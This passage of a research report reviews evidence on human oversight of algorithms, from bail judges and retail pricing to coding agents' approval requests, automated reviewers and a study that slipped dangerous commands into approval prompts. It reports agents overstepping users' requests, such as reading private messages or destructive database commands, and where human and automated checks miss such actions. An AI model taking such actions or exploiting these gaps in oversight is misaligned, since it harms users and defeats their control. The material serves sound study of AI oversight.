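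These judges worked in conditions that made careful review difficult. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. Passi and Singh would expect them to do better with more information and time, and the bail data don't rule that out. But the better judges had the same reports and short hearings, so the conditions cannot explain the gap between the two groups.

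More public attention did not improve judges' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

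### Overrides in shops and hiring

A company can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by blocking some overrides at random and observing the results. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* describes such an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products in the growth stage. One likely reason is that a tool trained on past sales has little data on new products.

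At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets discounts and category managers can increase them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that blocked the managers' changes for randomly chosen groups of products. The first lasted 15 days and involved about 32,000 products in 12 countries. To limit business risk, it covered only the half of the managers' changes that the company's forecasts rated worst. The second lasted 13 days, involved 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked every change in the treatment group. The table shows the effect of blocking on products that the managers had tried to reprice.

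| Effect of blocking managers' changes | Worst-rated half only | All changes |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | no significant effect |

The 237% is less dramatic than it looks because the baseline profit was probably small. Without the blocking, half of the products in the first experiment would have lost money, while the other half would have made some. The second experiment better indicates what would happen if Zalando removed human pricing altogether, and it showed no significant gain. Blocking the changes that the forecasts rated above the median reduced profit.

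Some of the bad overrides probably happened because each manager took the shortcut of choosing one discount for a product in every country, while the algorithm could set a different one in each. The good overrides may reflect knowledge of fashion trends that had not yet reached the sales data. Both experiments were also short, and two weeks of profit may overstate the algorithm's advantage because blocking the discounts left much more clothing unsold, and clothes lose value when the season ends.

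Zara, another fashion company, gave its managers recommendations for clearance prices. According to IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), an account of research on seven clearance campaigns, managers who followed the tool in a pilot raised clearance revenue by almost 6%. After Zara introduced it worldwide, managers sometimes ignored more than half of its recommendations, and those who overrode it more often brought in less revenue. Managers were used to watching how much stock was left, while the tool was designed to maximize revenue over the whole sale. Unlike Zalando, Zara did not block overrides at random, so stores with hard-to-sell stock may have both overridden the tool more and brought in less revenue.

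Zara's managers also overruled the tool more when they had too many recommendations to check. This fits the erosion view, although the overload led managers to override the tool more rather than approve its recommendations automatically. After Zara later presented the revenue from managers' decisions in a clearer form, those who had overruled the tool most followed it more.

There is weaker evidence of the same pattern in hiring. *Discretion in Hiring*, by Li, Hoffman and Kahn, studied the introduction of a job test at 131 locations of 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often made worse hires. Li and colleagues conclude that managers made exceptions out of bias, because exceptions based on better information would have led to better hires. But length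 of stay is a narrow measure of a good employee, and managers who overrule the test may be looking for other qualities.

### Where managers beat the algorithm

Peru's environmental enforcement agency got the opposite result when it let an algorithm replace managers in assigning cases. The agency penalises companies for environmental violations, and its legal analysts must finish each case before a statutory deadline. Managers had always assigned the cases. In 2023 the agency tried an algorithm designed to assign them so that analysts would complete as many as possible and have balanced workloads.

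Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, report a randomised experiment with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. The algorithm first drew up a list of cases for each analyst. In the final sample, 56 analysts received the cases on their lists. For the other 39, managers received the cases without the algorithm's lists and distributed them as they saw fit. Both methods therefore drew on the same pool of work.

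By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44% of the cases that managers assigned and 38% of those that the algorithm assigned. After adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that automation lowered the share of cases finished by 5 percentage points. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on bail. If the algorithm made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. Without the adjustments, the estimate is 4.3 points with a standard error of 4.5.

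The managers seem to have outperformed the algorithm by giving more of the complex cases to experienced analysts. Experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive a complex case under the managers, compared with 3 points under the algorithm. Most of the algorithm's disadvantage came from complex cases. The managers' analysts worked faster but did not appear to do worse work, since neither fines nor appeals differed detectably between the groups.

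Two features of the experiment favoured the managers. The agency had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the algorithm, so the algorithm could not have accounted for their abilities. The managers also had fewer analysts than usual to consider, which may have improved their choices. But missing information is also common outside experiments, because organisations often automate decisions before anyone has recorded the relevant facts. Ferreira and Cermeño León describe related results from tax audits in Senegal and environmental inspections in India, where taking decisions away from knowledgeable officials could also reduce performance.

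The experiment did not test managers as reviewers, because they never saw the algorithm's lists and could not correct them. Another result suggests that managers and the algorithm might work well together. The algorithm also suggested a completion date for each case, and the agency displayed these dates for some cases chosen at random. This raised timely completion by about 4 points, and the benefit was concentrated among cases that managers had assigned.

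### People and AI together

Each of these studies covers one organisation. Meta-analyses pool many experiments, though these are mostly less realistic. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

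Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their earlier work in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026. They used AI agents to find and read the studies and included only experiments with generative AI. The table gives the results as Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples. A negative number means the combination did worse.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
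| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If performance follows a bell curve, the newer figures mean that a person with AI would outperform a person alone about 65% of the time, but would do worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone about 60% of the time. The update draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 results allow the second comparison. Excluding eight unusual experiments changes the effect size for that comparison from −0.35 to −0.20.

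The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination. Even when a person and an AI are equally good, one will score higher by luck in a given experiment, and the analysis compares the combination with that higher score. This bias cannot explain much of the shortfall in experiments where the AI is far better than the person.

Whether human reviewers improve an AI's decisions depends largely on which of the two is better at the task. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the original analysis as finding that human-AI combinations usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, and better than either alone when the human was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example where the AI was better: people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone was 73% accurate, and people using the AI were 69% accurate. A principal who compared the result only with unaided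 people would see a 14-point gain and miss the 4-point loss from giving people the final decision.

Better arrangements may reduce that loss. In the 2026 update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the experiments also differed in other ways. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies in the original meta-analysis and found that most did little to help participants learn. Joint results appeared better in studies that told people how their decisions had turned out, though this evidence is tentative. In many workplaces, reviewers also never hear what happened after their decisions, so they cannot learn which overrides were wise.

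Another improvement is to collect the reviewer's judgement before they see the algorithm's answer, because a reviewer who has already seen the answer is not an independent check on it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

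Independent judgments are valuable because people and AI make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone.

Suppose an AI gets 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, a human gets 20% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. If the human ignores the AI and makes every decision, the error rate is 20%. If a second, equally accurate human settles each disagreement between the first human and the AI, the error rate falls to 7.2%, which is better than the AI alone. But the first human must judge every case, and the second must judge 26% of them. Someone who pays for one hurried reviewer with the AI's answer already on the screen should not expect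 the same benefit.

### Removing one human reader

In standard double reading for breast screening, two radiologists independently examine each mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

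Medicine can partly solve the problem of missing outcomes, because a cancer that screening misses may show up later. Doctors call it an interval cancer if they diagnose it before the next screening round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly divided 105,934 women between the two methods and published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

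| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that the new method reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. In the decision rule's terms, d rose, f stayed the same and k fell for the screening process as a whole.

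The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse, and it succeeded. The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the top of that interval was below the limit of 1.20 that the researchers had set in advance. The result is consistent with either a moderate fall or a small rise in interval cancers.

The extra detections are harder to interpret. Based on the published rates, screening found roughly 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, among about 53,000 women in each group. But the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Most of the extra cancers therefore had no matching diagnosis in the other group within two years. Some would have appeared later, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have caused harm.

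A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports removing the second reader from lower-risk cases but gives no direct evidence about removing the only remaining one. The software also marked scans for the first reader, so the trial can't separate how much of the improvement came from those marks and how much from reading the riskiest scans twice. The relocation view fits this trial well, because the hospitals moved radiologists' scarce attention to the cases most likely to need it.

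### Green's objection to required oversight

If reviewers often fail to improve decisions, laws that require human review may do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. Green argues that these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, an assumption most of the research contradicts.

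A promise of human review also makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. For example, Washington State allows its agencies to use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions only if a human meaningfully reviews the decisions. An agency that wants the technology therefore has a reason to appoint a reviewer, even one who achieves little. The agency and its supplier can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

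Green opposes dropping the reviewer and letting the algorithm decide, though someone who holds the accuracy view might conclude that governments should do so. Many government algorithms are inaccurate or biased, and a fixed rule cannot respond to circumstances that its designers did not foresee. Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

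The disagreement is largely about what to compare. Green compares people's decisions with and without the algorithm, while proponents of the accuracy view compare the algorithm's decisions with and without human involvement. In the meta-analyses, people using AI decide better on average than people alone, but no better than the AI alone when the AI outperforms people. The same evidence can therefore justify both adopting an algorithm as an aid and removing the human who uses it. To choose between these, a government needs to know how the algorithm performs alone, and only a minority of the pooled results in the 2026 update include that measurement.

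Green's claim about legitimacy is plausible but harder to test than the claim about reviewers' errors. Policies that allow algorithms if humans review their decisions do create an incentive to justify a poor system by promising review. To show how often this happens, researchers would have to find agencies that adopted a poor system they would have refused without that promise.

### From harmful overrides to removing the reviewer

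Even where overrides do harm on average, a principal could keep the good reviewers instead of removing all of them. In the bail study, differences in judges' skill persisted. A judge whose early cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's was, on average, 0.69 points above it in later cases. But Angelova and colleagues could not reliably classify individual judges, even with an average of about 610 cases per judge over three and a half years. Experience, gender and political party did not predict skill, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. A court could still restrict the judges with the worst records, if it accepted that the noise in those records would sometimes lead it to restrict the wrong ones.

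Good reviewers may also lose their advantage when the algorithm improves. The estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95% when they were compared with a more sophisticated one. A company that replaces its model several times a year may never collect enough cases to know which reviewers outperform the current version. It might do better to find out what its best reviewers know. The better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources. A court could add these factors to the algorithm's data or teach other judges to consider them.

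Another option is to limit overrides to the cases where they help. The car-parts retailer could let merchants overrule the tool only for growing products, and Zalando could block only the changes that its forecasts rate as poor. But Zalando's filter could block good overrides based on facts missing from the forecasting data, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example. A company could check for this by letting through a random tenth of the overrides its filter would block and tracking the results.

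A principal can also allow overrides in one direction only. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found that parole officers reduced reoffending when they overruled an algorithm to impose stricter supervision. But stricter supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anybody, so the result does not show that the officers picked the right people. A court that allowed only stricter overrides would also have to consider the parolees' loss of freedom and the financial cost of the extra supervision.

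Averages can also hide rare, very large losses. Suppose a reviewer's routine overrides cost a company an average of $10 per decision, but once in every 50,000 decisions the reviewer stops an error that would cost $1 million. Those catches save an average of $20 per decision, so the reviewer saves the company money overall. Yet a trial of 32,000 decisions would have a 53% chance of containing no such error, and the reviewer would then appear only to lose money. If a trial of n decisions contains no such error, the company can be 95% confident only that the error's rate is below about 3 ÷ n. For 32,000 decisions, that limit is about one in 10,700, nearly five times the rate in the example.

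The bail study has a version of this problem. When Angelova and colleagues weighted misconduct by its social cost, they used the lowest available figure for each category, so a murder counted the same as an assault. The judges' record would look better if their overrides were especially good at preventing murders. There is little reason to expect that, because after shocking cases the judges mostly detained more low-risk people. The risk of a disaster justifies having a reviewer only if the reviewer can recognise one in time.

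Other safeguards may stop the worst errors more cheaply than human reviewers. Zalando's pricing algorithm, for example, limits the size of discounts and how much a price can change in a week. A principal could rely on limits like these, stop reviewers from adjusting ordinary decisions, and keep someone with the power to halt the system. But that person would see almost only harmless cases, which produces approval fatigue.

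## What users of AI agents do with approval requests

Users of coding agents approve nearly every request they see, and many soon arrange to receive fewer requests. They still interrupt the agent and inspect its finished work, so the usage data give some support to both the erosion view and the relocation view. Three makers of coding agents have responded by handing routine approvals to an automated check. In the one large test that compared people with such a check, people stopped almost nothing that the check missed, although the test is better evidence about inattentive approval than about careful review.

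### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest body of usage data, covering millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code still started in Manual mode at the time. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions.

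Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

One explanation is that oversight has eroded because these users have grown careless after many sessions without an accident. Anthropic favors the explanation that they have switched to human-on-the-loop oversight, in which they let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong instead of approving each action.

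The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of active monitoring than it looks. People who approve actions by hand can stop the agent by refusing a request, but those who have turned requests off can only interrupt it. If people who approve by hand see five requests per turn and have an independent 3% chance of refusing each one, about 14% of their turns would contain a refusal. If another 20% of sessions then moved to full auto-approval, refusals would disappear from about 3% of all turns, compared with the 4-point rise in interruptions. With ten requests per turn, refusals would disappear from about 5% of all turns. On these assumptions, people stop the agent about as often as before, but later.

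Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's data, users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interrupting can redirect an agent that is building the wrong feature, but it is much less useful against a command that deletes a folder in under a second.

Individual users may not have changed their behaviour, either. The study covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start.

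Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. On the simplest tasks, a human was involved in 87% of tool calls (single actions such as running a command). On complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, the share was 67%. Claude judged whether a human was involved and sometimes detected one where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. The share may fall because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps increases. If so, oversight decreases as tasks get longer, whether or not they get riskier. However, only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, so most of the unapproved ones could probably do little lasting harm.

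Other usage data fit the change-of-method explanation better. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made on average about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Users who seemed expert in a task set off about 12 actions with each instruction, compared with 5 for novices, and their sessions succeeded more often. Laziness alone would not produce that pattern. But a user who chooses the plan and leaves the method to the agent may never see a command that goes beyond the plan.

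### What people approve without reading

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for reaching the internet or connected tools.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is a problem for the relocation view, because a review of the finished code cannot show that the agent read a password file or sent data elsewhere while writing it. A log of the agent's actions could show this, but only 20% of developers said they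 kept or audited one.

Projects also accept some of agents' finished work without a recorded human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 sets of changes that agents had proposed and projects had accepted in May and June 2026. GitHub, which hosts the projects, recorded no human reviewer for 44% of them. The person who ran the agent may have read the changes first, but GitHub would not record that.

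Wu and colleagues found only weak signs that users review dangerous work more closely than harmless work. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained 2%. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not use more safeguards. For six of the seven kinds of action, developers who worked on safety-critical systems gave approval without close review more often than other developers did.

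Developers say they are more selective when researchers ask about particular requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. About 77% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But only 48% said they read requests carefully in general, and 34% said they became less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

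Users of AI agents may have settings that permit actions they say they would refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, but it does not specify whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A Python program can read a password file or delete a folder, so someone who would never knowingly approve either may already have permitted both. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

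Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request did not explain what the command would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever code the script contains. These reports cannot show how risky automatic approval is, because people seldom report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

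### Commands and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic interprets this contrast as a sign that people approve commands by reflex.

The 97% alone does not prove this, since careful reviewers also approve nearly everything when few requests are harmful. Users also reject plans as a normal part of the work, since they may just want a different design. But the contrast does show that the same people do not approve everything an agent proposes.

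Users can judge a plan more easily than a single command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in commercial products show only a one-line command, while plans and side-by-side views of changed files give users much more information. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to sensitive files without close review. The survey cannot show whether line-by-line inspection made developers more careful or whether they inspected changes that way because they were already careful.

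### An automated check becomes the default

Anthropic introduced the automated check as a preview in March 2026 and extended it to all users in July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, unless someone had already chosen another setting.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an original design in which reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. The reviewing model checks all other actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow an action it should block. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system involves the user again.

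The check ignores very broad permission rules, such as one that allows any Python program, so under the new default a user who had already allowed everything gains a reviewer, although not a human one. Users who read each request carefully lose their own review, and Anthropic called the change "arguably a regression" for them. An early version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

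In October 2026, Anthropic announced the same default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps, including an assistant that works in a web browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* advises users to watch closely, or to return to manual approval, when money, important files or messages sent in their name are involved. The safety figures Anthropic published in August came from Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about email and shopping, where users may have no easy way to undo an action or test the result.

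Cursor, another maker of coding agents, now starts new users with a similar check, also to counter approval fatigue. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write that the check handles only actions that a sandbox or a list of permitted commands has not already settled. It blocks about 4% of these actions and interrupts the user in about 7% of chats. The check can open a script before the agent runs it, which a person reading a one-line request rarely does. Gomes and McPeak do not compare the check with human reviewers, so their figures show how rarely it interrupts people but not how much harm it prevents.

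OpenAI made automated review available in its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions stop for a human about 200 times less often than under manual approval. In the paper's illustration, an agent takes 10,000 actions, 720 of which would have needed a person's approval. The automated reviewer approves 713 and denies 7, and only 3 reach the user. This removes human oversight, because a person no longer has to approve those 720 actions, though OpenAI's documentation calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Whether it makes users less safe depends on whether the automated reviewer or a person catches more unsafe actions.

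### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison, which went as follows:

1. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation measured.
2. As they worked, Claude Code asked them to approve its actions in the usual way.
3. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.
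4. The company recorded whether the tester approved the command, and Anthropic compared the answer with what auto mode did with the same command.

The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed only 6 that the testers refused.

The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. Testers approved 800 of those 937 and refused the other 137. They also refused 6 commands that the check allowed, for a total of 143 refusals. Neither the check nor the testers stopped the remaining 110 commands.

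| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' marginal catch rate was therefore

6 ÷ 1,053 ≈ 0.6%

Adding a tester to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were also least useful where the check failed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands it wrongly allowed. They caught 6, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. Commands that looked harmless to the model apparently looked harmless to people too. A principal who assumed the two were independent and multiplied their miss rates would overestimate the protection from having both.

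In the earlier coding example, one command in 1,000 is harmful and costs $2,000, and reviewing 1,000 commands costs about $600 in time and needless blocks. With a marginal catch rate of 0.6%, those reviews prevent about $11 of harm. They would pay for themselves only if a harmful command cost more than about $105,000. A company could therefore drop most approvals and still be right to require them for commands that can destroy a $200,000 database, even with a reviewer as inattentive as these testers.

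### How much the test shows

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the agent and an agent that runs without stopping is more useful to its customers. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in his commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests do not keep people safe. He also notes that the check would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

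The testers had little reason to be careful. The code was not theirs, a bad command could not hurt them, and they may have assumed that a study environment was safe. An engineer with access to a company's customer records has more to lose, so the test probably underestimates how often such an engineer would refuse a request, though nobody has measured by how much.

Human reviewers would have to improve more than sixfold to match the check, but a smaller improvement would justify keeping them alongside it. If attentive engineers caught half of what the check missed, their marginal catch rate would be 5.5%, nearly ten times the testers' rate. In the coding example, these engineers would be worth keeping if a harmful command cost about $11,000 or more.

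The published results also omit how often the testers refused harmless commands. Blocking 89% of dangerous commands is less impressive if the reviewer also blocks many safe ones. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions by the company's employees, which suggests that its catch rate does not come from blocking everything.

A separate experiment shows how much human performance depends on the setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers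 refused dangerous commands.

Yan's participants had three advantages: they read a plain description of each action, they knew that their job was to decide on permissions, and more than a third of the requests were overreach. The actions were also milder, and users might welcome some of them. For example, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The two catch rates therefore measure different things, but the gap between them suggests that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

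Anthropic supports its test with data from real use in May and June 2026. A model re-graded sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action (comparable to deleting rows from a live database) that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure for auto mode sessions was 2.4%.

This comparison is much weaker than the experiment because users chose their own modes. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes by hand, so manual sessions may have involved more dangerous work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, for example, severe harm would occur in 63 per million manual sessions and 72 per million auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look safer. Without the share of all sessions that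 were flagged in each mode, the figures cannot show which mode leads to more harm.

### Whether fewer questions would restore attention

If people approve dangerous commands because they see too many harmless ones, a principal could keep the human reviewer and send fewer approval requests. Turan's simulation supports this. When the reviewer can handle 25 requests before tiring, 57% of dangerous actions get through if every action is sent for review, but 42% get through if only the riskiest 64% of actions are sent. Sending more than that uses up attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous actions.

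Early in a session, Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands, less than the 20% that the simulation's exhausted reviewer still catches. After 50 or more requests, they stopped about 5%. But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of their failure. If they had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and approved the other 874.

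Fatigue may not explain all of the decline. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the late group may contain more people who were careless throughout. But testers who already used agents at work may have arrived with a habit of approving everything. Months of rare, meaningful requests might break that habit, even though a few quiet minutes at the start of a study would not.

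Yan's experiment also tested asking people fewer questions. In a second group, a model handled the actions that looked safe and asked people about only 10 of the 18, including all seven cases of overreach. Although 70% of the requests they saw deserved a refusal, these people blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the 59.6% among people who reviewed all 18. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the results may not apply to long working days. But they provide no evidence that a shorter, more relevant list alone makes people more careful.

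A third group wrote its own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach, and the group blocked only about 40% of it overall. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision to a moment when people tend to agree, even though it looks cautious. A "never" rule would have blocked all access to private data without stopping anything the user needed, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

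An automated check can reduce the number of approval requests. Suppose it flags 89% of harmful commands and 0.4% of harmless ones, and one command in 1,000 is harmful. It would then flag about five of every 1,000 commands, and nearly one in five of those would be harmful. Reviewing only the flagged commands would be much easier than looking for one harmful command in 1,000.

But that person could also approve commands that the check would have blocked. At $10 per needless block, blocking every flagged command costs about $40 per 1,000 commands. A human who allowed every harmless one would save nearly all of that, for about $2.50 in review time. If the same person wrongly approved 46% of the harmful ones, as Yan's second group did with overreach, the company would lose about $820. In this example, the human should have the final say only if they wrongly approve fewer than about 2% of the harmful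 commands they see. Asking a person makes more sense when a needless block is expensive, such as one that delays an urgent repair to a live system, and the request can describe in plain words what the command will do.

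## How better agents and competition change the choice

As AI agents improve, they make fewer harmful mistakes, so each human check is less likely to prevent one. But companies also trust better agents with larger tasks, so each remaining mistake can do more harm. Whether a reviewer is still worth paying depends on which change is larger, how well people catch rare mistakes, and how much of the loss the company itself bears.

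### Fewer errors, larger losses

In the coding example, where one command in 1,000 is harmful, an engineer who catches half of the harmful ones prevents $1.00 of harm per command at a cost of about $0.60. If a better agent issues a harmful command only once in 10,000, the same engineer prevents $0.10 of harm per command, so the company should stop the reviews.

The company may then trust the better agent with its customer database, where a harmful command costs $20,000 instead of $2,000. The engineer's review again saves an expected $1.00 per command, so the company should bring it back. At a catch rate of 50%, review pays whenever p × L, the expected loss per command without review, is above $1.20. If the error rate falls tenfold, review is still worth keeping only if the loss from each error rises more than sixfold. The company therefore can't tell from the agent's capability alone whether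 it needs more review or less.

Longer tasks can also cancel out better reliability. An agent that makes one harmful mistake in 1,000 commands has about a 10% chance of making at least one in a task of 100 commands. An agent that is ten times as reliable has the same chance in a task of 1,000.

Two systems with nearly equal accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second may have needed less review because it gave better warning of which answers were likely to be wrong.

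Better AI can even lead a company to use less of it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. More capable AI is more productive, but the company also gives it wider access to data and systems, so a break-in does more damage. Solving Choi's profit equation for the best level of deployment gives

deployment = capability + readiness + 1 − 2 × √(capability × severity)

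where readiness is how well the company's processes suit AI, and severity is how much damage a break-in does at a given level of capability and deployment. With invented values of 6 for readiness and 4 for severity, the best level of deployment is 4 when capability is 1. It falls to 3 when capability is 4, and returns to 4 when capability is 9.

The result depends on the assumption that more capable agents get more access. A company can prevent this by giving each agent only the access its task requires, but many companies don't. Choi cites a 2026 survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed, but points out that this doesn't show that more capable agents get more access.

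### Why people miss rare errors

The calculations so far kept the engineer's catch rate at 50%. But people miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

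Experts doing their own jobs show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the scans read in that period showed cancer, and the hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

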